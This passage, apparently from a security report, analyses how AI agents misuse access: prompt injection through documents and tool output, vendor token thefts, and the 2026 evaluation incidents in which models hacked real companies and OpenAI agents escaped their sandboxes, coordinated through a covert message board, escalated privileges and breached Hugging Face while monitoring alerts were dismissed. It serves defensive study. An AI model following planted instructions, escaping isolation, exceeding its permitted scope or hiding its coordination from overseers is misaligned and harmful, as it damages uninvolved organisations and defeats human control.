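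Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability is a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler, and the compiler never has to work out whose permission applies.

An AI agent can become a confused deputy through what it reads. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice to the company whose finance manager uses the report assistant, and the invoice contains a line asking for the staff salary list. The supplier can't open that list, but the assistant can, and it can also send e-mail. If the assistant treats the line as an instruction, the document store and the mail service each check its token and find it valid. Neither check covers where the instruction came from. The access graph therefore needs a node for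 everyone whose text the agent reads, with an edge from each of them to the agent, because any of them may be able to use everything the agent can reach.

Dantuluri and Sundi checked whether common software for building agents would stop this kind of misuse. In LangGraph, they replaced the model with a fixed script so that the result would not depend on how easily a particular model could be fooled. LangGraph allowed tool calls outside the task. They also found no built-in check in the code of CrewAI or AutoGen, though none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system. MCP's authorization rules tie each token to one server, which prevents its use at another, but by Dantuluri and Sundi's reading, the rules do not prevent an agent from misusing a token at the server it was issued for.

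Capabilities would help only partly. If the manager's request gave the assistant access only to the approved records, the assistant couldn't read the salary list, whatever the invoice contained. But Tymshare's compiler had fixed code that used one file for statistics and another for output, while an agent decides for itself how to use its permissions. If the task requires both the salary list and e-mail, the assistant needs access to both, and the injected line can still lead it to e-mail the list.

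### Connectors that become dangerous together

For data to leak in this way, an agent needs access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send data out. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) cites a 2025 article whose title calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that reads private files but has no contact with the outside can't leak them to anyone there. If it reads web pages and sends messages but sees no private data, an outsider may get it to send nonsense but won't learn any secrets. An administrator could approve a file connector, then a web search tool and later a mail connector, each for a good reason, and create the danger only with the third approval.

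Zhao, Hou and colleagues (*Parasites in the Toolchain*, 2025) measured how these abilities are distributed across real tools. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers and used a language model, with human reviewers, to pick out 5,666 that might have at least one of the three. They then ran these tools in a real application and confirmed that 1,062 had at least one.

| What the tool could do | Number of tools |
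|---|---|
| Only bring in text from outside | 472 |
| Only read private data | 391 |
| Only send data out | 180 |
| Two of these | 17 |
| All three | 2 |

Of the 1,062 tools, 1,043 had just one of the abilities. A reviewer who checked each tool separately for the ability to leak data by itself would therefore approve nearly all of them. The census counted available tools, not the combinations people install, so it doesn't show how many working agents have all the abilities. It also left out servers that are more complicated to install.

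Zhao and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can search social media, read local files and send e-mail. The user asks for recent posts about a conference, and one of the posts contains instructions for AI assistants. The assistant follows them, opening a settings file on the user's computer and e-mailing the contents to a stranger. The file holds API keys, which the stranger can then use to reach other services directly, even if the assistant's access is revoked.

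The outside text may also come from a connected tool. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrates this with a hostile weather server and a banking server connected to the same assistant. The weather server has no permission at the bank, but it can place instructions in what it returns to the assistant, which can query the bank. No real customer lost data in the experiment. Claude Desktop, the application tested, asked the user before each tool call, as MCP's documentation recommends, but the protocol did not enforce this, so another application could have made the calls without asking. Users also had no ready way to set a boundary between the two servers.

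Removing any one of the three abilities breaks the combination. Outside text is the hardest to give up, since reading e-mails and web pages is often why people use an agent. Restricting where data can go usually interferes less with the agent's work. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), which catalogues mistakes by developers of MCP servers, warns against passing one tool's output, without trimming the content or checking the destination, to another tool that sends or stores it. The report assistant needs only one recipient, so a mail connector that accepts only that address would prevent it from sending the salary list to the supplier.

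Such a limit works only if it covers every way an agent can send data out. One of the two tools in the census with all three abilities runs commands on the user's computer, so an agent with that tool can send data without a mail connector. A company that sorts its connectors into readers and senders by name would probably put this tool in neither group.

### A coding assistant with access to other projects

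In their penetration tests, Eykholt and colleagues found both problems, the confused deputy and excess reach, in one product, an assistant that diagnosed bugs in GitHub projects. A user described a bug in an issue, a public report attached to the project. When the project's owner put a special tag on the issue, the assistant received its text and a copy of the repository, then proposed a fix.

Someone who could view the code and open issues, but not change anything, could influence the assistant through the text of an issue. The assistant often treated that text as correct even when it contradicted the code, so an outsider could shape the fix it recommended to the owner. The product's team regarded the tag as the owner's consent to anything the assistant then did. But the assistant worked from the issue's raw text, which can include content that GitHub does not display, so the owner could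 approve instructions they could not see on the page.

The assistant's excess access made this worse, because its container could also open the stored copies of other repositories. The testers found that someone allowed only to open an issue in one project could use the assistant to get data from projects they had no permission to see. The testers worked in an isolated copy of the product, and no customer was affected as far as their account shows.

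| Principal | What it was meant to do | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Person who opens an issue | View the code and report bugs | The assistant and, through it, the container |
| Assistant | Read one repository and propose a fix | Everything the container could open |
| Container | Run one job | Stored copies of other repositories |

Before the tests, the team had relied on the owner's approval and a list of permitted commands. Both were meant to control what the assistant did, but neither changed what the container could open. Eykholt and colleagues gave the team the technical details it needed to fix this. Giving each container access only to the repository for its current job would block access to the other projects, even if a hidden instruction still fooled the assistant.

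## Access that comes through vendors and contractors

The team behind the bug-fixing assistant could act on the testers' findings because it controlled the container. A company doesn't have that control over an outside service it connects to its systems. Suppose the finance manager's company signs up for a hosted chat agent that answers customers' questions from the company's sales records. Somebody approves the connection, and the vendor receives a token that gives it access to those records.

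The company can see that the connection exists and what scope it has, but not where the vendor stores the token, which of the vendor's employees can read it, or whether somebody has copied it. The vendor also holds tokens for its other customers, probably in the same place, so one break-in can expose hundreds of companies. If the vendor rents its servers from one supplier and sends conversations to another supplier's language model, an intruder at either may reach the sales records. The company can't map the parts of the access graph that lie outside its own systems.

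### The life of a vendor's grant

An employee grants a vendor access by approving the scopes listed on a consent screen. Vendors tend to request every scope their product might use, including those for features the customer never turns on. Unless an administrator has restricted which outside applications employees may connect, one employee can give a vendor access to anything their own account can open.

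A vendor's chat agent works at night, when nobody from the customer is logged in, so the vendor usually stores a refresh token from the customer. Anyone who can read the vendor's token store may be able to use that token too.

If a thief uses the access granted to a vendor's application, the customer's log records the thief's requests under the application's name, as it does the vendor's own. An unfamiliar network address or an unusually large export might reveal the theft, but only to someone who knows what the vendor's normal traffic looks like.

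When the employee who approved a vendor's connection leaves the customer's organisation, some services revoke the vendor's access along with the employee's account, and others keep it active for the organisation. The customer isn't told when an engineer leaves the vendor, and can't check that the vendor removed the engineer's access to the tokens.

The vendor's token may still work after the customer cancels the subscription. The customer has to revoke the grant at the service that accepts the token, as with the keys left in abandoned code. Revocation does not affect sales records that the vendor has already copied to its own systems.

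### The Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their clients and sales. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, an intruder it tracks as UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers between 8 and 18 August 2025. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported that the stolen tokens included refresh tokens. Google told the site that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the intruder may not have taken data from all of them.

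The tokens gave access to Salesforce records on users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. CyberInsider reports that the intruder searched these records for secrets such as passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Support cases may contain such secrets because a customer reporting a broken connection may paste in the key that isn't working. A grant that covered only Salesforce could therefore expose services unrelated to Drift.

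Salesloft later confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025. A client alert from the law firm McDermott, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, gives these dates and adds that the stolen tokens connected Drift to several applications, including Google Workspace. By late August, Google's researchers had found attacks through these other connections. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that they advised treating any authentication token for those integrations as compromised.

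*Google warns UNC6395 stole data via Salesforce integrations* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's access and that the app was removed from AppExchange, Salesforce's marketplace. Because access was revoked centrally, hundreds of customers didn't have to find the grant themselves. But this did not disable an Amazon key that the thieves had already copied from a support case. Google's group told organisations to review every integration connected to Drift, revoke and rotate the credentials for each, and search the connected systems for signs of intrusion. According to McDermott, some of the companies involved thought the thieves wanted contact and support details for later attacks. A company can't replace its customers' names and phone numbers as it can credentials.

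### A grant from a company that was not a customer

On 19 April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, published a security bulletin about an intrusion. Its chief executive named Context.ai, which makes AI tools, as the compromised third party. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to malware that infected Context.ai in about February. The attackers used Context.ai's OAuth tokens for Google Workspace to get into Vercel's internal systems, where they reached environment variables for a limited number of customer projects. Environment variables are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and API keys.

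Context.ai's own bulletin supports the first part of this chain. The company had identified and blocked an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March. It later learned that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its consumer users, and that one of these tokens appeared to have been used to access Vercel's Google Workspace. The bulletin, as quoted in The Hacker News (2026), states that "Vercel is not a Context customer", so someone at Vercel had most likely connected the tool individually with a work account.

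| Step | What it gave access to |
|---|---|
| Infected machine at Context.ai | Context.ai's systems |
| OAuth token of a Context.ai user | Vercel's Google Workspace |
| Foothold at Vercel | Environment variables of some customer projects |
| Secrets in those variables | Whatever services accepted them |

A business that hosted its shop at Vercel had no dealings with Context.ai, yet its database password was within three steps of a malware infection at that company. Vercel's investigation later found a small number of other compromised accounts, and some customer accounts that intruders had entered separately. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* quotes Vercel as saying these separate compromises did not appear to have originated on its systems, so the Context.ai grant does not explain every account in the investigation.

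### Evaluations with an open internet connection

Vendors can also put outsiders at risk. In 2026, AI systems from several developers got into the systems of uninvolved companies during tests built by the contractor Irregular, an Israeli security firm that simulates cyberattacks to find out what models can do before release. Models in such tests run without some of their usual safeguards so that developers can measure their full ability, which makes the network boundary more important than in ordinary use.

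Anthropic went public first. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July prompted it to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six runs in which a Claude model entered the real systems of three organisations altogether:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In four runs it extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
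- Claude Mythos 5 registered its own account at PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further.
- An internal research model found exposed credentials at an unrelated company and used them, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

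Irregular and Anthropic shared responsibility for the set-up. Irregular built the environments and chose the fictional company name. Anthropic's prompt stated that the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the hidden information it had to retrieve. But the connection was open, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It says either company could have checked the connection before the tests or watched the logs during them. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure for his firm's part, and says that isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended". Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests.

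Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, after a press report earlier that day. The press identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, but according to AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page, Meta had not publicly confirmed this. In a statement carried by The News, Meta attributed the error entirely to the contractor, saying that "a misconfiguration by independent testing company Irregular" had given a model internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Two days after Meta's confirmation, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to Mark Zuckerberg in which the senator treats the matter as Meta's responsibility and questions the company's containment, anomaly detection and process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. A customer that decides to run a model without safeguards has good reason to check for itself that the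 boundary is secure, even if a contractor built it.

Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during tests in May. Google confirmed the tests only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the model guessed a password at a company that shared the fictional target's name, and entered the other two using credentials it found in public code repositories. Irregular said that the internet connection had been open unintentionally.

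| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | 30 July, by the company | 5 August, after a press report | 18 September, after a press report |
| Stated reason for the open connection | Misunderstanding with Irregular | Misconfiguration by Irregular | Access left open by mistake, according to Irregular |
| Outside organisations entered | Three, and more in a case found later | One | Three |
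| Company's view of the model's conduct | Operational failure at first, misalignment later | Neither an escape nor an advanced attack | Not misalignment |

OpenAI also disclosed an Irregular test in which a fictional name matched a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures by the firm's customers to a single evaluation scenario and says the incidents are not materially separate. This fits the cases in which a model mistook a real company for a fictional one with the same name, but conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. The open connection is a better candidate for the common cause, and it would have mattered whatever name Irregular had picked.

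### Who found out, and when

Irregular says it told the laboratories in late July, but Anthropic seems to have notified Irregular first. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, found the three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular on 27 July. It also notified the three organisations, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin (2026) whether other clients had had the same problem, as reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said that by then it had already told every laboratory concerned, a group that includes Google. It says it timed its statement out of respect for its customers' processes, and a contractor may well owe its clients that discretion. But as a result, the public learned of one fault bit by bit over seven weeks, as Constantin (2026) describes in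 *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

Google told ETV Bharat that it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended (*Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). Gemini stopped in each case once it identified the company as real, but by then it had already used a guessed password or somebody else's credentials. Stopping once is also weak evidence that a model would stop again. In July, Anthropic welcomed the fact that its research model had stopped an attack. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic replayed that run from various points, and the model continued the attack on most of the other paths, so the original stop may have been luck.

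The September assessment also withdrew other parts of the July account. Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 had ignored considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, and when the researchers strengthened that evidence, it still attacked until the evidence became unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

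Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it, and staff found it about seven months after the event, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that has agreed to investigate. A letter published by Representative Casar's office had already criticised a three-month gap between event and discovery, and complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents unprompted. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and reports no further cases as severe.

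### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. They have resumed under new practices, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out on 31 August. The post concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now has to commit to the following:

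1. Run tests in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should go to the model's own API, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox.
2. Verify this configuration before every evaluation. Under close supervision, have the model look for ways out before the real tests begin.
3. Check that the task is solvable. When a target is offline, agents often look for another way to finish, which takes them out of scope.
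4. State the permitted targets and actions as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid rule if the connection turns out to be open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes a false statement.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that goes out of scope.

The list assigns each check to someone before the test starts, which the earlier arrangement apparently didn't. It still depends on evaluators keeping their promises, and it is less firm for tests that need the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. For such tests, Anthropic says it will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

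Irregular lists its own changes, including clearer documentation of each set-up, more manual review and repeated checks that fictional names have not become real domains. It says monitoring is difficult because the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a simulated attack look suspicious even when everything is going to plan. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said Google had worked with the tester on changes to its processes.

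### How the usual controls would have fared

Most companies start by asking a prospective vendor to describe its security in a questionnaire. A questionnaire sent to Salesloft in January 2025 could not have revealed an intrusion that began in March. Vercel would have had no reason to send one to Context.ai. A setting that stops employees from connecting unapproved applications to their work accounts would have helped Vercel more, because it applies when an employee tries to grant access.

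Audits examine more but cover only a particular period. An auditor who examined Salesloft's development platform between March and June might have found the intruder. At Irregular, set-ups varied between experiments, so an annual audit could have approved a well-run experiment and missed the faulty one. Checking the connection before each run is narrower than an audit but would probably have caught the fault in minutes.

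Contracts can require prompt notice, preserved evidence and help with an investigation. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the Irregular cases, notes that testing contracts cover the specific engagement but not the infrastructure underneath. It asks whether an evaluator who discovers a faulty configuration three months later could tell a customer whether that customer's runs had passed through it. To answer, the evaluator would need a record of the version and configuration behind each run and of who approved it. Contract terms like these shorten the search after an incident but do not close the vendor's connection.

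Some cloud services let customers hold the encryption keys to their own data. This protects against someone who copies the stored files, but the service still has to decrypt records for any request it accepts, and Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens. A customer could instead keep the Salesforce token on its own gateway and make Drift send requests through it. A thief could also steal Drift's credential for the gateway, but the gateway could block bulk exports, and the customer could shut it down without waiting for Salesloft. Running a gateway for every chat tool would be a lot of work.

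Narrow grants that expire protect best against the token thefts. A chat agent needs to look up a contact and record an enquiry, but it seldom needs to export every support case. A token without that permission would have given the thief far less to search for keys. Short-lived access tokens would not have helped, because the thief also had refresh tokens. If the thief took those by the end of June, a rule that ended every grant after 30 days unless the customer approved a new one would have made them useless before the exports began on 8 August. But employees would have to approve their tools again every month, and people who do this repeatedly often stop reading the screen.

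### What the law requires of customers and suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. A firm remains fully responsible for its legal duties when it relies on a technology supplier. It has to assess suppliers before signing and keep a register of its contracts with them. Where a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its regulators the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for ending the arrangement. European supervisors directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical to the financial sector.

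NIS2, an EU directive adopted in 2022, covers a wider range of sectors, including energy, transport, health and cloud computing. It takes effect through national laws. Organisations within its scope must manage the security of their supply chain and consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier. After a significant incident, they must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. If a vendor handles personal data on a customer's behalf, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies. The vendor needs the customer's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, and must report a personal data breach to the customer without undue delay.

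These duties suit a case like Drift, where customers had a contract with a known supplier. They would be harder to apply to Context.ai, because an employee's individual sign-up is easy to leave off a register of contracts, and because Context.ai was not a direct supplier to businesses hosted at Vercel.

Supplier rules govern relations between a customer and its suppliers, so they don't cover the companies whose systems the models entered during Irregular's tests. Those companies had no contract with Irregular or any laboratory, and therefore no audit rights or agreed notice period. Any claim they have would rest on general law, and Martin lists legal liability and disclosure standards among the questions still unanswered.

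## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, credential by credential

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems during a test. Like the companies hit during Irregular's evaluations, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. But this time OpenAI ran the test itself, without a contractor, and nobody had left an internet connection open by mistake. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct route to the internet. They got out, and then into Hugging Face, through a series of credentials and permissions, helped at some points by previously unknown software flaws.

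Two accounts let readers follow the agents from one identity to the next. Hugging Face published a timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran the test with reduced safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it never meant to release. The research model's agents did most of what follows.

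Both companies conclude that the agents were trying to get the solutions to their test tasks, which the agents inferred Hugging Face might host. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from those 198.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 groups, according to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, dates 7,677 of those actions, or 44%, to Saturday 11 July.

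### The shared credential for software packages

Agents that write and test code need to install software packages, which normally come from public registries on the internet. OpenAI instead had them use Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory fetched packages from outside and passed copies to the sandboxes. Many research workloads used the same credential to access it.

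OpenAI calls this a reader credential in its table of events, but agents could also use it to store files. In May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the package service asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. They did this without exploiting a software flaw. A download-only credential would have stopped them from leaving files, and separate storage for each run would have stopped one agent from reading another's notes.

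Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated the July attack with METR, counts roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. The agents could share what they found, including credentials, on the message board. Once one agent posted a bearer token there, all the others could use it.

### Administrator rights on the package service

On 26 June, agents exchanged the shared credential for an administrator's token by exploiting an unknown flaw in how the package service renewed tokens. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts, which would keep working after the token expired. They later used their administrator rights to run commands on the service.

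OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and brought up a rebuilt version the next day. It removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions with the flaw. But the sandboxes could still reach the package service, which could still reach the internet. On 8 July, agents used another previously unknown flaw to contact a public website through the package service, and they set up a second message board by a different method. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead.

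The package service was a confused deputy, because it used its own internet connection on behalf of agents that had none. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), a security engineer's analysis, treats this as an ordinary design failure, in which every isolated agent could reach the same shared component with network access. If the service had been able to connect only to the registries it copied packages from, the agents probably could not have used the flaw to reach Hugging Face.

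Allowing anonymous access may also have made the flaws more dangerous. JFrog has since patched them, and Willison (2026) counts eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), JFrog warns in the notes that an attacker could combine the flaws into a critical attack if the service accepts anonymous users. JFrog turns this off by default and advises against it in production. OpenAI's instance evidently allowed some anonymous access, since on 9 July it issued year-long access tokens to callers that had not identified themselves. The agents failed to turn these into administrator tokens. They regained administrator rights only on 13 July, when they used another previously unknown flaw to steal the key that the service used to sign its tokens.

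### Credentials that anyone could find

The agents next needed somewhere outside OpenAI to work from. They found an application, published by a customer of the cloud company Modal, that would run code for anyone. They needed no credential to use it because it had no login. Modal's chief technology officer points out, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Modal's own platform was not at fault. For storage, the agents used an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, after finding the account's credentials in a public archive of pasted text. In total, they used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services, though in two of those accounts they only read data.

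On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the site. All of them worked and allowed their holders to publish datasets, an ordinary permission for a user. The agent posted the tokens on the message board.

The 14 tokens would have been useless if they had expired quickly or been revoked as soon as they appeared in public. That might only have slowed the agents down, though. Exposed tokens seem to have been easy to find, since agents in unrelated runs in May had already used several belonging to other Hugging Face users. The agents might also have managed without exposed tokens. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a reconstruction from public evidence, reports that agents tried to build software to solve the puzzles that keep automated programs from opening accounts.

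### The secrets of a production worker

When a user publishes a dataset, programs called workers in Hugging Face's dataset server open it and show visitors the first rows. Each worker has credentials for the internal systems it needs, and those credentials were among the settings it could read while running.

Early on 11 July, an agent published a dataset that exploited a flaw in this processing and made a worker return its settings. Twenty-six minutes later, the company's production credentials were on the message board, although the agent had not run any code at Hugging Face. That afternoon, an agent used a different flaw in the same software to run a command on a worker. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

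A worker's credential gave access to more than the dataset the worker was processing. One agent running GPT-5.6 took such a credential from the message board and read ten protected rows of a dataset used for evaluating models. The agents were looking for this kind of material, and this agent didn't need administrator rights to get it. A credential valid only for the dataset a worker was opening would have blocked this.

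The workers ran on a cluster, a group of machines that software called Kubernetes manages together. Each machine had its own identity for taking part in the cluster, and any program on the machine could ask the cloud provider for the matching credential. Another GPT-5.6 agent obtained one. The machine's direct permissions let the agent look up its own machine and worker, but the cluster refused its requests to list resources more widely or read stored secrets.

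Agents running the research model got further with the same type of credential. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, an analysis of Hugging Face's timeline, explains that a machine could also request tokens for other services' accounts. One of these accounts belonged to the storage driver, which connects disks to programs and had permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster. An agent used that permission to start a program with full access to the underlying machine, took control of that machine and spread to eleven machines in total.

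The machine had few permissions of its own, but an edge in the access graph connected it to an account with many. Either removing the storage driver's permission to start programs or refusing any program that asked for full access to its host would have removed the danger at the end of that path. Hugging Face has since stopped programs in the cluster from obtaining the machine's credential, according to noze.

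### The connector shared across clusters

Hugging Face uses a tool to manage access to its clusters, and a connector links the tool to them. Late on 11 July, an agent used a compromised worker's account to read the secret that held the connector's credential. The two companies agree on this but give different descriptions of what the agent gained.

According to Hugging Face's account, as relayed by both trackr.live and noze, several clusters shared the connector, and the connector's identity belonged to the group with the highest administrator rights, which noze attributes to a provisioning error. The agent had full administrator rights on two clusters "within one second". OpenAI writes that the agent used the credential to list about 54 destinations and obtained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster.

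The two accounts may differ because Hugging Face describes what the credential allowed, while OpenAI describes what the agent did with it. Members of the highest administrator group can change a cluster's contents as well as read them, so an agent with that access could have altered the contents even if it only listed them. Hugging Face could inspect the connector's settings, so it is the better source on the connector's permissions. OpenAI, which had the agents' logs, reports that a few hours later agents started programs in two other connected clusters, one of them with full access to its host, but it does not say that they used the connector's credential.

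A tool that manages access to many clusters needs some rights in each, but it doesn't need one credential that works everywhere. If each cluster had its own connector credential, limited to what the tool does there, stealing one would not have given an agent access to the other clusters.

According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code in one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters.

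### Keys to the network, the code and other identities

The agents also read the cluster's other stored secrets. One entry held 136 keys, according to trackr.live. The agents went on to use at least three of the keys they found in the cluster's secrets.

One credential was a key to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects the company's machines across different locations. The key was labelled for automated build jobs. Agents used it to add the outside machine at Modal to the network, and noze reports that they could then reach 181 devices. A key limited to the few machines a build job needs would have kept most of those devices out of reach.

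Another key signed the identity tokens that Hugging Face's services accept from one another. An agent that holds a signing key can make its own tokens, with any identity and expiry date, so it does not need to steal them. Agents forged a token this way and downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another set of security tests.

The third credential gave access to source code. Agents downloaded four private repositories and opened a draft pull request, a proposed change to the code. OpenAI says the agents modified a private repository and set off an automated build, but that the request was closed and its branch deleted before anything reached production. According to noze's summary of its review, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had write access but found no unauthorised commits or branches, possibly because the review describes what was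 left after the deletion. trackr.live adds that a rule about what the build system would execute prevented harmful changes to the build scripts, one of the few cases where a limit stopped the agents.

Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets connected to the security tests. It found no changes to public models, datasets or software packages. But the agents had collected database passwords, tokens for the company's messaging service and dozens of API keys for outside services, and Hugging Face had to identify these before it could replace them. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded their data. Replacing only those would have left most of the stolen credentials working.

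### Alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, the day after the agents became administrators of the package service, a monitoring tool reported that something was probing the research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

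OpenAI doesn't explain that advice, though it concedes that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The decision is understandable, since hacking tests normally involve probing a network. Irregular said much the same about the logs of its own simulations. Checking whether the agents had permission to use the systems they were probing would have distinguished an intrusion from normal test activity.

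The run continued until the agents overloaded the package service on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised account with administrator rights. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed its repairs had fixed the problem. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

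Hugging Face's monitoring also picked up the intrusion while it was under way. Several of its security systems produced signals, but they did not raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. The security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

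At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from identities connected to the package service. Agents in a separate run had found signing keys left over from the earlier activity and made themselves administrators again. While responders investigated, agents used stolen tokens to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials, including some for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The agents' actions that day were not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents again gained far more from stored credentials than from the machine they had started on.

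The stolen credentials connected the two investigations. On 20 July, 23 days after the decision to let the run continue, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the Organization 1 account and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them after its own intrusion. It had also come across the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package service.

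This record depends mainly on OpenAI's account. Redwood Research and METR took no payment for their review, although METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI set the review's dates and that nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later. The review therefore can't establish why OpenAI let the June run continue.

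### Which steps needed a flaw

| Step | Unknown flaw it needed | Permission or setting that made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the first message board | None | Package credential that could store files |
| Becoming administrator of the package service | Token renewal | One credential shared by many workloads |
| Reaching the internet | Package service | Service's open connection to the outside |
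| Running code at Modal | None reported | Application without a login |
| Publishing datasets at Hugging Face | None | User tokens exposed in public |
| Reading a worker's secrets | Dataset processing | Production credentials in the worker's settings |
| Running code on workers | Dataset processing | None |
| Taking over a production machine | None reported | Storage driver that could start programs anywhere |
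| Administering other clusters | None | Connector credential with the highest rights |
| Entering the VPN, private files and source code | None | Keys stored together in the cluster |

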